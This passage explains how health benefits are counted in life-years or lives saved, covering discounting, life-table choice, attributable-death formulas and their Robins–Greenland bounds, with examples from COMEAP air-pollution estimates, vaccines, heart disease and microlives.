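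Published totals sometimes omit the number of years over which the life-years would accumulate. EPIC's *Tightening the U.S. Pollution Standard Would Save 6.6 Million Life Years* describes the effect of lowering the American limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms. It attributes about 2.5 million of the life-years to Los Angeles but does not give that number of years.

COMEAP compared its total with earlier estimates for England and Wales. Removing all human-made particles there would save 34.1 million life-years, against 13.2 million for ending the deaths caused by passive smoking and 8.1 million for ending those caused by road traffic accidents.

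Any error in the estimated risk carries through to the total almost in proportion. In 2022, COMEAP's *Statement on quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5* raised the estimated increase in death rates from 6 percent to 8 percent for every ten micrograms, based on a review of 25 studies, and kept the same lag. Using the new figure in the 2010 calculation would raise the gain from a one-microgram cut to about 26 days per newborn and the total to about 5.4 million life-years. The statement warns that the 8 percent figure probably includes some harm from other pollutants found alongside fine particles. In the five studies that adjusted for nitrogen dioxide, the estimated increase dropped from 7 percent to 2 percent.

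### Why the total has no natural limit

The 106-year horizon is arbitrary, and a longer one would give a larger total. Once the population has adjusted to a lasting cut in death rates, the cut adds about the same number of life-years every year indefinitely. COMEAP concluded that the undiscounted gain grows without limit as the calculation is extended.

Totals that grow without limit make policies hard to compare. In a stationary population the size of the United States, a permanent one-day gain in life expectancy yields about 11,500 life-years a year. After roughly a thousand years, the total would exceed the 11.7 million life-years lost in the pandemic Goldstein and Lee modeled. By the same arithmetic, any permanent gain would eventually outweigh any temporary disaster.

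Economists avoid this result by discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a rate r, a life-year t years from now counts as 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t of a life-year today. A constant annual gain that lasts for ever then has a finite value, equal to that gain divided by r. At 3 percent, 2,050 life-years a year for ever are worth about as much as 68,000 life-years now.

COMEAP tested three rates on its estimate for removing all human-made particles in England and Wales:

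| Discount rate | Weight of a life-year 50 years ahead | Weight of a life-year 100 years ahead | Total over 106 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 34.1 million |
| 1.5 percent | 0.48 | 0.23 | 15.2 million |
| 3 percent | 0.23 | 0.05 | 7.8 million |
| 6 percent | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2.9 million |

Even the lowest discount rate removes more than half of the total, as much as halving the estimated harm of the pollution would. Discounting also makes the lag matter more, because it gives more weight to the early years. Spreading the response over 30 years lowers the total by about 15 percent without discounting and by about 30 percent at a rate of 1.5 percent.

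### Whether to discount life-years

The usual argument for discounting life-years is that costs are discounted too. A government discounts future spending because money it does not spend now can earn a return. Suppose a screening programme costs £1 million and saves ten life-years whether it runs this year or next. If the government discounts the cost at 3 percent but not the life-years, running the programme a year later would save the same ten life-years for about £971,000 in today's money. The same reasoning applies again next year, so the programme never starts. The argument is weaker for a pollution rule, because each year of delay also loses the life-years the rule would have saved that year.

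Uncertainty is another reason for discounting later gains. A later government may repeal the rule, or new technology may clean the air anyway, and then those gains will not appear. But uncertainty is better handled by multiplying each gain by the probability that it will happen. That probability need not fall by the same percentage every year, so a fixed discount rate is a crude substitute for estimating it.

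Economists also discount future money because people will probably be richer, and an extra pound matters less to the rich. Rising incomes have the opposite effect on the value of life-years, because richer people are willing to pay more for an extra year. British officials who assess air-quality policies therefore discount future benefits but raise the monetary value of a life-year as incomes grow. COMEAP estimates that the combined effect is a discount rate of 1.5 percent or less.

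The main objection to discounting is that a year of life in 2110 will be worth as much to the person who lives it as a year is to someone today. At a discount rate of 3 percent, one life-year now outweighs 19 life-years a century from now, and at 6 percent it outweighs more than 300. The people who would live those years have no say in the choice of rate. COMEAP called this a question of justice between generations and declined to recommend a rate, but asked that whoever chooses one be open about the reasons.

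The objection applies more strongly to some of the life-years than to others. Many of them go to people who are already adults, who will mostly receive them in old age. A 30-year-old may reasonably care less about an extra month at 85 than about one at 35, and discounting that person's gain takes nothing from anyone else. Discounting the gains of people born after the policy begins, however, gives those people less weight merely because they will live later. A single total hides this difference, but COMEAP's table records every extra life-year by age and calendar year, so an analyst can discount the two groups separately.

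## How life-years are converted into lives saved

To convert the example's 164,000 life-years into lives saved, analysts have to choose how many years count as one life. They have three defensible choices, and the highest resulting number of lives is almost seven times the lowest.

| Years counted as one life | What the years stand for | Lives "saved" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | A whole life from birth | about 2,050 |
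| 40 | The remaining life of a middle-aged person | about 4,100 |
| 12 | The average time people lose when they die | about 13,700 |

Dividing the total life-years by 80 gives the number of complete lives, from birth to old age, that they would fill. New Zealand researchers used this method to convert the avoidable deaths of Māori children into "statistical lives" of 78 years. It suits deaths in infancy, because a baby who dies loses nearly a whole life. For a policy that mostly postpones deaths in old age, it produces a small number of 80-year lives, although nobody the policy helps gains close to 80 years.

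Dividing life-years by 40 assumes that each life saved is that of a middle-aged person. Americans who reach 40 have 41.0 years left on average, so this divisor suits hazards that kill people of working age, such as dangerous machinery. Economists often make a similar assumption when they derive the value of a life-year from the value of a whole life.

Dividing by 12 suits hazards that raise death rates by the same percentage at every age, because the extra deaths then occur at the usual ages, mostly in old age. COMEAP's figures for human-made particles in 2008, nearly 29,000 deaths and 340,000 life-years, imply about 12 years per death. *Does air pollution kill 40,000 people each year in the UK?*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, attributes about 5 percent of British deaths to particles. About 600,000 people die each year, so this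 gives about 30,000 deaths, close to COMEAP's figure.

The same divisor agrees with the count of deaths in the example, since 171 postponed deaths a year for 80 years come to 13,700.

When the total number of life-years is large, the choice of divisor can change a headline figure by millions of lives. COMEAP's 36.5 million life-years from removing all human-made particles would be about 456,000 lives at 80 years each, or 3 million at 12. A reader given both figures can divide the life-years by the lives to find how many years were counted as one life.

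### Treatment and prevention in heart disease

Which of two policies ranks higher can depend on whether we count deaths or years. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell sharply in rich countries in the late twentieth century, and researchers have long disagreed about how much of the fall was due to medicine and how much to healthier populations. Several teams tried to resolve this with IMPACT, a large spreadsheet model that combines data on treatments with data on risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. *Why choice of metric matters in public health analyses* (Gouda, Critchley and colleagues, 2012) compared four pairs of IMPACT studies. In each pair, one study counted deaths postponed and the other counted life-years gained.

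| Country and period | Treatment's share of deaths postponed | Treatment's share of life-years gained | Years per death postponed by treatment | Years per death postponed by healthier risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–2000 | 52% | 35% | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Ireland, 1985–2000 | 47.5% | 31% | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| England and Wales, 1981–2000 | 42% | 21% | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| Scotland, 1975–1994 | 41% | 25% | 6.5 | 13.5 |

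In the United States, better treatment accounts for 159,300 postponed deaths (52 percent) and healthier risk factors for 149,600 (48 percent). Measured in life-years, healthier risk factors account for 65 percent and better treatment for 35 percent. In the other three countries, healthier risk factors account for more than treatment on both measures, but the gap is much wider in life-years.

Deaths postponed by healthier risk factors add more life-years, on average, than deaths postponed by treatment. The model counts a death as postponed by treatment if the patient lives at least 12 months longer than they would have under the old treatment, so a patient who gains one year counts as much as one who gains twenty. These patients usually have heart disease already, and because treatment doesn't cure it, many die of it within a few years. Lower cholesterol or blood pressure slows the disease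 before it becomes serious, and someone who never develops it can expect to live about as long as other people of the same age. Some of the people who benefit this way are also fairly young. Deaths before 65 postponed by healthier risk factors make up 15.9 percent of all postponed deaths but account for 36.2 percent of the life-years gained.

The result depends on how many years the researchers assigned to each postponed death. They gave people who stayed free of heart disease the life expectancy of the general population. For people with undiagnosed disease, they used a figure halfway between that and the survival of heart-attack patients. Gouda and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may seem "speculative and even arbitrary", but they think the estimates for risk factors are too low if anything, because people with healthier risk factors should outlive the average. Keyfitz's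 objection to cause-eliminated life tables also applies here, but it implies that the estimates may be too high, because people spared from one disease may be unusually prone to others.

Still, the American reversal would hold despite a large error. Treatment would again account for more life-years only if each death postponed by healthier risk factors added less than 7.3 years, instead of 13.7. People who had avoided heart disease would then live barely longer than patients who had been treated for it, which is hard to believe.

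### Fifty-eight years or six

The number of life-years per life saved varies even more between vaccines. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) models the effect of 50 years of immunisation against 14 diseases in 194 countries. It compares deaths since 1974 with the deaths predicted if nobody had received the vaccines. The estimate is that vaccination prevented 154 million deaths and added 9.0 billion life-years, or 58 years per death prevented. Children under five account for 146 million of the prevented deaths, including 101 million babies in their first year.

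John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented just over 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to October 2024 and saved 14.8 million life-years, according to HealthDay (2025). That is about six life-years per death prevented. People aged 60 or over accounted for 76 percent of the life-years saved, and children and adolescents for 0.1 percent.

| | Deaths prevented | Life-years gained | Years per death |
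|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and other routine immunisation, 1974–2024 | 154 million | 9.0 billion | 58 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, to October 2024 | 2.5 million | 14.8 million | 6 |

Over 50 years, routine immunisation prevented about 60 times as many deaths as the COVID-19 vaccines did in four years, and added about 600 times as many life-years.

Shattock and colleagues also report 66 years of full health gained per death prevented. This is more than the 58 years of life gained because it also counts healthy years gained by people who would otherwise have survived with a disability, so it is not the average number of years gained by each person saved. Polio vaccination accounts for 1 percent of the deaths prevented but about 8 percent of the healthy years, since polio paralyses far more people than it kills.

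The six-year figure for COVID-19 is much less certain. Ioannidis and colleagues' sensitivity analyses range from 1.4 to 4.0 million deaths prevented and from 7.4 to 23.6 million life-years saved. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that the first year of vaccination alone saved 353 million life-years. They used an earlier model's estimate of 14 to 20 million deaths prevented that year, which works out to 18 to 25 years per death. The two teams' estimates differ by a factor of six to eight in deaths and 24 in life-years.

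At American death rates, people have about six years left in their middle to late eighties, and 18 to 25 years left between their late fifties and late sixties. Goldstein and Lee's estimate of 11.7 years for Americans who died of COVID-19 falls between the two. Benjamin and colleagues multiplied the deaths prevented in each age group by the average life expectancy for that age and country, which assumes the people saved were no frailer than others their age. This assumption can explain only a little of the gap if existing illnesses had shortened COVID-19 victims' remaining lives by only about a year, as Goldstein and Lee's sources suggest. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the ages of the people saved in each model.

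### Which life table supplies the years

Nobody can observe how long a person who died would otherwise have lived, so analysts look up the remaining years in a life table. Shattock and colleagues used the United Nations' life expectancy for each country and year. A baby saved from measles in a poor country in 1980 therefore counts for fewer years than a baby saved in a rich country in 2020.

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the harm done by different causes of death and illness, uses one standard life table for everyone. The table is based on the lowest death rates observed at each age anywhere in the world and gives a life expectancy at birth of more than 85 years. Because nearly all the deaths in the immunisation study were of small children, using this table would raise the years per death from 58 to more than 80. The total would rise by roughly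 40 percent, to between 12 and 13 billion life-years, while the number of lives saved would stay the same.

The right life table depends on what the analyst wants to know. The country's own table gives a better estimate of the years a vaccine added, because a child who escapes measles may still die of malaria or in childbirth twenty years later. The standard table measures how far a death fell short of the longest lives people now achieve. A death at a given age therefore counts equally in every country, which makes the table suitable for comparing the burden of disease between rich and poor countries. But it overestimates the years gained from a vaccine wherever other dangers remain.

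Analysts can also go below the national average and use the survival of patients. The IMPACT studies did this for heart disease, and the remaining years differ greatly at the same age:

| American men in 2000, by age | General population (years left) | Survivors of a heart attack, without heart failure | Survivors with heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.7 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 19.9 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
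| 80 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

A programme that keeps a 60-year-old man with heart failure alive saves one life. It gains 3.6 life-years if the analyst uses the life table for heart failure patients and 19.9 if the analyst uses the one for the general population. Analysts often use the general table for patients as a shortcut, which here would overstate the life-years gained more than fivefold.

### Why avoided deaths fade

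Announcements often report how many lives a policy saves each year, but after a lasting improvement that number eventually falls to zero, as it did in COMEAP's simulation.

A stationary population of 60 million with a life expectancy of 80 has about 2,050 deaths on an average day. Suppose that, after the new rule, everyone dies exactly one day later than they otherwise would. The delay lowers the total number of recorded deaths by one day's worth, about 2,050. After that, the country again records about 2,050 deaths a day.

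The number of these missing deaths matches the number of lives calculated by dividing the life-years by 80, and the match is exact in a stationary population. Births continue at the old pace, so 2,050 missing deaths leave 2,050 more people alive at any time, and over 80 years those people live 164,000 life-years.

In practice, a gain builds up gradually. Rabl (2006), in *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes*, worked out how the number of deaths then changes over time. If D is the usual number of deaths a day and g is the rate at which the average postponement is growing, measured in days gained per day, the new number of deaths is

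D ÷ (1 + g).

Deaths are below normal only while the postponement is still growing, that is, while g is above zero. If the postponement grows over a year from nothing for people due to die at the start of January to ten days for those due to die at the end of December, the deaths that would have occurred in 365 days are spread over 375, and deaths run almost 3 percent below normal. Once the postponement stops growing, g is zero and deaths return to their normal level, D.

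How quickly the dip in deaths closes depends on how fast bodies recover from past exposure. Studies of former smokers suggest that 30 percent of the recovery has a time constant of 1.5 years and the other 70 percent a time constant of 13 years. A time constant is the time in which the remaining damage falls by about 63 percent. Rabl considers it speculative to apply such figures to air pollution, but they give a sense of scale. If life expectancy eventually rises by six months and the time constant is ten years, the formula puts deaths about 5 percent below normal at the start, a little under 2 percent below after ten years, and about 0.25 percent below after thirty.

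COMEAP's simulation also shows that multiplying the first year's fall in deaths by the number of years can overstate the total about threefold. Deaths fall by almost 3,000 in the first year, and repeating that fall every year until 2050 would give about 126,000 fewer deaths. But in the simulation, about 42,000 extra life-years are lived in 2050, which means about 42,000 more people are alive. With the same number of births, the total fall in deaths up to then is also about 42,000.

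The fading also affects comparisons between policies. Kulik, Nusselder and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Tobacco Control Scenarios*, simulated three anti-smoking policies in the Netherlands, where about 125,650 people died each year at the start. One policy nearly doubled the price of tobacco, another doubled the odds that adult smokers quit, and the third halved the rate at which children aged 10 to 18 took up smoking. For the price rise and the quitting programme, the reduction in yearly deaths first grew, then shrank, and finally disappeared as the people spared grew old. The benefit to health remained, and in 2060 healthy life expectancy for men was 71.6 years with the price rise and 70.2 without it.

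The programme for children had almost no effect on deaths for most of the 50 years, because people who don't start smoking at 15 avoid illness mainly after age 50. By 2035, it had reduced the number of people with at least one of nine chronic diseases by only 118, compared with 92,796 for the price rise. By 2060, the reductions were 17,465 for the programme and 79,467 for the price rise. Counting only the deaths avoided over ten or twenty years would therefore make keeping children from smoking look nearly useless.

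The drop in yearly deaths after a hazard is removed fades over time, which makes official estimates of the deaths due to it easy to misread. In *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley criticise the common inference that removing a hazard will permanently lower yearly deaths by the number attributed to it. In the example, if the rule lapsed for any single future year, about 171 more people would die that year. It is therefore fair to say that the rule postpones about 171 deaths every year, but not that yearly deaths will stay 171 lower.

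Counting deaths from one disease can make a good treatment look harmful. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, imagine a drug that prevents heart disease and has no side effects. More of the people who take it eventually die of cancer, because fewer die of heart disease first. An analyst who compared only the number of cancer deaths would advise against the drug. Comparing ages at death would show that it lengthens lives.

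Net counts of deaths leave out most postponements, because a person spared this year is counted when they die in a later year. Rabl found the same problem for days with high pollution. Dividing the life lost because of one such day by the extra deaths recorded on it gives almost 100 years per death, far more than the frail people who make up most of air pollution's victims could have lost. Rabl concluded that pollution must bring forward many more deaths than appear in the daily records, and that nobody can determine how many from those records.

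### Microlives

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a unit for small risks based on life expectancy rather than deaths. *Using speed of ageing and "microlives"* (Spiegelhalter, 2012) defines a microlife as half an hour of life expectancy. The name reflects the fact that a million half hours is about 57 years, roughly the length of adult life after 35. At the death rates of the time, a 35-year-old man in England could expect to live another 45 years and a woman another 48. Because death rates were falling, Spiegelhalter considered 55 years more realistic, which is close to a million half hours.

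Red meat is one example. In a large study, people who ate an extra portion a day had a 13 percent higher death rate. If that difference lasts from age 35 onwards, a man's average age at death falls from 80 to 79. Spread over the remaining 45 years, the lost year comes to about a week per year, or half an hour per day, so an extra daily portion means a loss of about one microlife a day.

As a rough rule, each 10 percent added to the death rate takes away one microlife a day. A closer approximation of the daily loss in microlives is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio multiplied by 10.9 for men or 9.3 for women. This formula is Keyfitz's rule in another form. Dividing 10.9 by the 48 half hours in a day gives 0.23, which is the life-table entropy for English men measured from age 35.

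By this measure, a person loses about one microlife a day by smoking two cigarettes, watching two hours of television or being five kilograms overweight. Taking a statin gains one, and the first 20 minutes of moderate exercise gain two. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day loses about ten microlives, or five hours, which Spiegelhalter describes as ageing 29 hours every day.

Microlives can also be used to measure the effects of policies and places. The Winton Centre estimates that British particle pollution shortens life by about seven months per death. Spread over 50 years of adult life, that is just over 15 minutes a day, or half a microlife. It also estimates that breathing Delhi's air for a lifetime shortens life by about three hours a day compared with air at the World Health Organization's target at the time, though this extends the American risk estimates to much dirtier air. Spread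 over the same 50 years, the 20-day gain from a one-microgram cut is about a minute and a half a day, and the one-day gain in the example is about five seconds a day.

Microlives avoid the need to choose a divisor only when they describe one person's average gain. If 60 million people gain an average of one day each, or 48 microlives, the total is about 2.9 billion microlives. Dividing that total by a million gives about 2,900 lives saved, but dividing by a million microlives means choosing a divisor of about 57 years.

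Spiegelhalter lists several other limits. A microlife is an average over many people and whole lifetimes, so it does not describe the effect of a single cigarette or of a habit at a particular age. Like other conversions from hazard ratios, the estimates assume a constant ratio. They come from comparisons between groups of people, and the habit may not cause the whole difference in death rates, especially in studies of diet. Starting at 25 or 45 instead of 35 changes the figures by about 20 percent. The unit also does not account for the quality of the time gained or lost.

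Half an hour a day sounds more urgent than a year at the end of life, and Spiegelhalter used the daily figure partly to counter people's tendency to dismiss losses in the distant future. But a 35-year-old smoker still has 24 hours in each day, and the lost time comes off the end of life. Brunekreef and colleagues suggest using a person's "real age" for the same purpose, which is higher for people with harmful habits.

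Spiegelhalter also worried that people might use the unit to trade one habit against another, for example by exercising to make up for drinking. That may be partly reasonable. In a British study of smoking, drinking, inactivity and poor diet, multiplying the separate hazard ratios of the four habits gave 3.99, close to the 4.04 for people who had all four.

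## Whether many people gain a little or a few gain a lot

Suppose five people would die at the ages of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. Because of smoke from a nearby factory, they die at 69, 70, 71, 72 and 73 instead. Together they have lost five years. Each of them may have died a year early, or the person who would have reached 74 may have died at 69 while the other four died when they would have anyway. The ages at death are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which one happened.

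Other explanations also fit these ages at death. The people due to die at 71 and 74 might have died at 69 and 71, losing two and three years, while the smoke did not affect the others. Anywhere from one to five people could have been harmed, but the total loss is always five years, because the ages at death add up to 360 without the smoke and 355 with it.

When a country of 60 million gains an average of one day of life per person, everyone may gain a day, or one person in about 4,400 may gain 12 years and everyone else nothing.

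### What ages at death can show

A randomised trial assigns people at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so the two groups are alike on average. It shows how many people in each group have died by each age, but not how long each person would have lived in the other group, which is needed to count the people the treatment helped or harmed.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland showed in 1989 and 1991 that researchers can use such data to estimate the total life-years lost if the two groups are comparable and the hazard never lengthens anyone's life. Even then, researchers cannot estimate how many people's deaths the hazard brought forward.

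Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, explains the result with imaginary twins. In each pair, one twin breathes the smoke and the other does not, and each would have died at the other's age if they had swapped places. Anyone who knew the pairs could subtract one twin's age at death from the other's to find how many years each exposed twin lost. Real studies have only the two groups and cannot match people into such pairs. Morfeld shows that a calculation from group death rates still gives the right total of years lost, however the people are paired.

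The five people provide a test of the calculation. At 69 one of them dies, when no unexposed person would, so there is one extra death. At 70 one of the four survivors dies. One in five unexposed people dies at that age, so we would expect 0.8 deaths among four survivors, which leaves 0.2 extra deaths. The calculation then multiplies the extra deaths at each age by the average time left to unexposed people who live past that age.

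| Age | Deaths with the smoke | Deaths expected at unexposed rates | Extra deaths | Average years left | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 73 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 2.72 | 2.28 | | 5 |

The total loss is exactly five years of life. The calculation gives 2.28 extra deaths, which is wrong in both scenarios because the smoke harmed either five people or one.

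Individual rows are also unreliable. The table lists three lost years for the death at 69, but that person lost either one year or five. The age-by-age formula for gains in life expectancy, which multiplies postponed deaths by remaining years, has the same limit. Its total is correct, but it doesn't show that people who die at a given age gained the years listed for that age.

Researchers also cannot split the total among causes of death. Morfeld was criticising an analysis of American uranium miners that estimated the years they had lost to lung cancer. That estimate depends on an assumption about how radiation brings death forward, which researchers cannot test with the miners' death records.

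Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020) use these results to argue that the policy terms "premature deaths" and "statistical lives saved" can mislead, in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*. Neither observational studies nor randomised trials, they argue, can establish how many deaths a hazard brought forward.

### Why the standard formula can be too low or too high

Attributable deaths are the deaths in a year that a standard formula assigns to a hazard. If R is the relative risk of exposed compared with unexposed people, the formula assigns to the hazard the fraction

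(R − 1) ÷ R

of all deaths among the exposed. With a relative risk of 1.06, a group that would have had 100 deaths has 106. Six of the 106 are extra, or 5.7 percent. The extra deaths in the table above come from the same formula. At 70 the smoke raises the death rate from one in five to one in four, so R is 1.25 and the fraction is 0.2.

Suppose smoke shortened everyone's life by one year. A person who died at 70 would otherwise have reached 71, so the smoke hastened that death. The formula attributes only a fifth of the death to the smoke, because someone else would have died at 70 without it. In this case, the formula undercounts the deaths that smoke hastened.

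Now suppose that the smoke killed only the person due to die at 74. The other four die on schedule, but the death at 70 is now one among four people, compared with one among five in the unexposed group. The death rate at 70 is higher because a person who would have survived that year is missing. The formula therefore attributes a fifth of that death to the smoke, which did not cause it, and larger fractions of the later ones, so it overestimates the number of deaths the smoke caused.

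Robins and Greenland also found the limits. The share of people harmed cannot be smaller than the widest gap between the two survival curves, because the people in that gap are dead with the hazard and would be alive without it. In the example the gap is never more than one person. If the hazard multiplies the death rate by the same R at every age, the share still alive falls from S to S^R. The gap between S and S^R is widest when S equals R^(−1/(R − 1)), and its width there is

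(R − 1) ÷ R^(R/(R − 1)).

The upper limit is 100 percent, which means that the hazard hastened every death.

| Relative risk | Fraction given by the formula | Smallest possible share harmed | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 5.7% | 2.1% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 15% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 38% | 100% |

For small hazards, the lower limit is about 0.37 (1/e) times the formula's figure, according to Hammitt and colleagues. The number of people harmed is therefore most uncertain for the kind of hazard that changes life expectancy by days or weeks. At a relative risk of 3, the largest possible number of people harmed is less than three times the smallest, but at 1.06 it is nearly fifty times the smallest.

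Greenland warned in 1999 that the mistake had become a social problem, using workers' compensation decisions as the example. Some courts and compensation schemes have asked whether a worker's job more probably than not caused an illness. They have required a relative risk above 2, because the formula then gives a probability above 50 percent. A worker exposed to a hazard with a relative risk of 1.5 fails this test, since the formula gives only 33 percent, even though the job may have brought the illness forward in every exposed worker who fell ill.

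Even an exact count of the deaths hastened by pollution would be a poor measure of harm. Rabl noted that if pollution hastened everybody's death by an undetectably small amount, the count would equal the total number of deaths, however dirty or clean the air was.

### An argument about Europe's premature deaths

In 2015 a project of the World Health Organization's European office recommended risk figures for the European Union to use in its air policy. The article presenting them cited a forecast of 340,000 premature deaths from air pollution in 2020. Morfeld and Erren (2016), in *Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants*, objected that nobody can calculate the number of premature deaths from relative risks, and that the Global Burden of Disease study made the same mistake.

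Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues at first defended their project's method. In *Response to “Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants”* (2016), they divided the deaths of exposed people into those that would have happened at the same time without the exposure, those the exposure accelerated, and those that would never have happened without it. Everyone dies eventually, so the last group is empty when researchers count deaths from all causes. Héroux and colleagues concluded that the formula must therefore be counting the accelerated deaths correctly.

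The example of the five people shows that this does not follow. All their deaths were inevitable, yet the formula gives 2.28 when the answer is one or five. The reply also quoted Greenland's remark that everyone exposed to the atomic bombs in Japan, even those with only minor damage, may have lost some life. If so, the formula's count for the survivors is far too low.

In a second letter, in 2017, Morfeld and Erren accepted that deaths which would never otherwise have happened make no sense as a category when the outcome is death itself. They then applied Robins and Greenland's limits to the project's own relative risk of 1.064 for every ten micrograms of fine particles. The formula gives a fraction of 0.060. The true share of deaths advanced could be anywhere from 0.023 to 1, so the formula's count could be 94 percent too low or 164 percent too high. (The letter prints the lower limit as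 0.028, apparently a misprint, since its own equation and the 164 percent both give 0.023.)

In the project's last reply, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) did not dispute that the formula's result can be too high or too low. They called the number of premature deaths "a reasonable albeit ambiguous estimate" and said they had never meant it to refer to identifiable people. They also pointed out that the 340,000 figure came from a European Commission document. Several of them had served on COMEAP when it made much the same argument in 2010. Brunekreef and colleagues had argued in 2007 that pollution probably contributes to the deaths of everyone who breathes it, more in some people than in others.

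Both sides ended up preferring years of life lost, but they still disagreed about whether the number of deaths was a usable approximation or an error that needed a published correction. Morfeld worked for an institute of the chemical company Evonik, but the objection in the letters rests on a mathematical proof, and their opponents conceded it. Morfeld and Erren also said that analysts who use years of life lost should not break the total down by age or cause and then weight the parts.

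The agreement has had little effect on practice. *Attribution of Health Hazards to Sources of Air Pollution* (2025) notes that researchers often express health hazards as a rate of premature deaths, and it uses that measure too.

### Twenty-nine thousand deaths

COMEAP's figures of nearly 29,000 deaths and 340,000 lost life-years describe the burden of human-made particles in a single year, 2008. The committee reached them by estimating how many fewer people would have died that year if cleaner air had lowered death rates.

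People in the UK were breathing an average of 8.97 micrograms of human-made particles per cubic metre. If the risk of death rises by 6 percent for every ten micrograms, the relative risk at that level is about 1.054, which means that 5.1 percent of deaths are attributable to the particles. About 569,000 people aged 30 or over died in the UK that year. COMEAP did the calculation separately for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and arrived at 28,861 attributable deaths. It then multiplied the attributable deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age to get the life-years lost.

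A simpler method subtracts each person's age at death from life expectancy at birth. The committee rejected it because it gives a negative loss for anyone who lives longer than that average, which would imply that pollution had lengthened their life. The other methods the committee tried all gave totals close to 340,000.

Dividing the life-years by the deaths gives about 11½ years each. COMEAP explains that this is the average remaining life expectancy of everyone who died after 30, because the calculation raises death rates by the same percentage at every age from 30. So it doesn't show how much life a typical victim of pollution lost. If the air had been twice as dirty, the deaths and the life-years would both have roughly doubled, and the average would still have been about 11½ years.

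The committee then divided the 340,000 life-years among different groups of people:

| Who lost time because of pollution in 2008 | Number of people | Average loss each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 30 or over | 38.3 million | 3 days |
| Everyone aged 30 or over who died | 569,000 | 6 months |
| Half of them | 290,000 | 1 year |
| Those who died of heart and circulatory disease | 191,000 | 2 years |
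| A tenth of those who died | 58,000 | 6 years |
| Only the "attributable" deaths | 29,000 | 11½ years |

Every row of the table is consistent with the data. The committee considered it extremely unlikely that pollution had affected every death equally, or that it was the sole cause of 29,000 deaths and had no part in the rest. Because particles kill mainly through heart and circulatory disease, the committee thought it more reasonable, though speculative, to suppose that pollution had contributed to the earlier deaths of up to 200,000 people, who lost an average of about two years each.

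A more extreme case than the last row is possible. At a relative risk of 1.054, Robins and Greenland's lower limit is 1.9 percent of deaths, or about 11,000 people. If the same relative risk had applied throughout their lives, those 11,000 would have lost about 31 years each. That is even harder to believe than the committee's extreme, but only knowledge of how particles damage the body can rule it out.

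Medical records cannot show whether many people gain a little or a few gain a lot, because most causes leave no distinctive trace in the body. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, point out that this holds even for smoking and lung cancer, one of the strongest links known. A doctor can certify that a patient died of lung cancer, but not that the patient would have avoided it by not smoking. COMEAP contrasts pollution with road accidents, shootings, and mesothelioma after asbestos exposure, where it makes sense to speak of particular victims.

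The committee therefore avoided the terms "premature deaths" and "statistical victims". It noted that if pollution contributes a little to every death, the whole population arguably dies prematurely. It preferred to describe the burden as an effect on mortality equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths at typical ages. It thought the number of deaths was best understood as a step in calculating the life-years.

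Attributable deaths from different hazards also overlap, because several causes can contribute to one death. Our World in Data's *How do researchers estimate the death toll caused by each risk factor* cites almost 11 million deaths worldwide from high blood pressure in 2019 and almost 8 million from smoking. The death of a smoker with high blood pressure can be counted in both figures, so adding up the deaths from every risk factor does not give the total number of deaths.

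The estimate of 29,000 attributable deaths is uncertain in two ways, and more research would reduce only one of them. The committee's experts saw a 50 percent chance that the true risk was between 2 and 9 percent for every ten micrograms, which would mean between about 9,000 and 40,000 attributable deaths. Larger studies can narrow that range, but they cannot show how many people's deaths pollution had hastened.

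### Heart drugs from the age of 50

Doctors face the same gap when they offer a healthy patient a drug such as a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Finegold, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention*, modelled a lifelong treatment that lowers the risk of dying of heart disease or stroke by 30 percent. Men with average risk who started at 50 gained an average of 7 months, but 93 percent gained nothing, and the other 7 percent gained an average of 99 months, or more than eight years.

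| Who starts the drug | Average gain | Share who gain anything | Average gain among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 50, half the average risk | 3 months | 3.4% | 92 months |
| Men aged 50, average risk | 7 months | 7% | 99 months |
| Men aged 50, twice the average risk | 12 months | 11.1% | 107 months |
| Men aged 80, twice the average risk | 6 months | 11.5% | 56 months |

In the three groups who start at 50, higher risk makes a gain more likely but hardly makes it larger. The men in each group are identical at the start, so differences within a group come entirely from chance.

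The split comes from how the model treats chance. Finegold and colleagues compare the risk of death to throwing a pair of dice every day. Without the drug, a six on either die is fatal, and with the drug only a double six is. The simulation gives each man one fixed series of throws and works out his age at death with and without the drug. If the throw that kills him without the drug is also fatal with it, he gains nothing. Otherwise, he lives until the next double six, which is years away on average.

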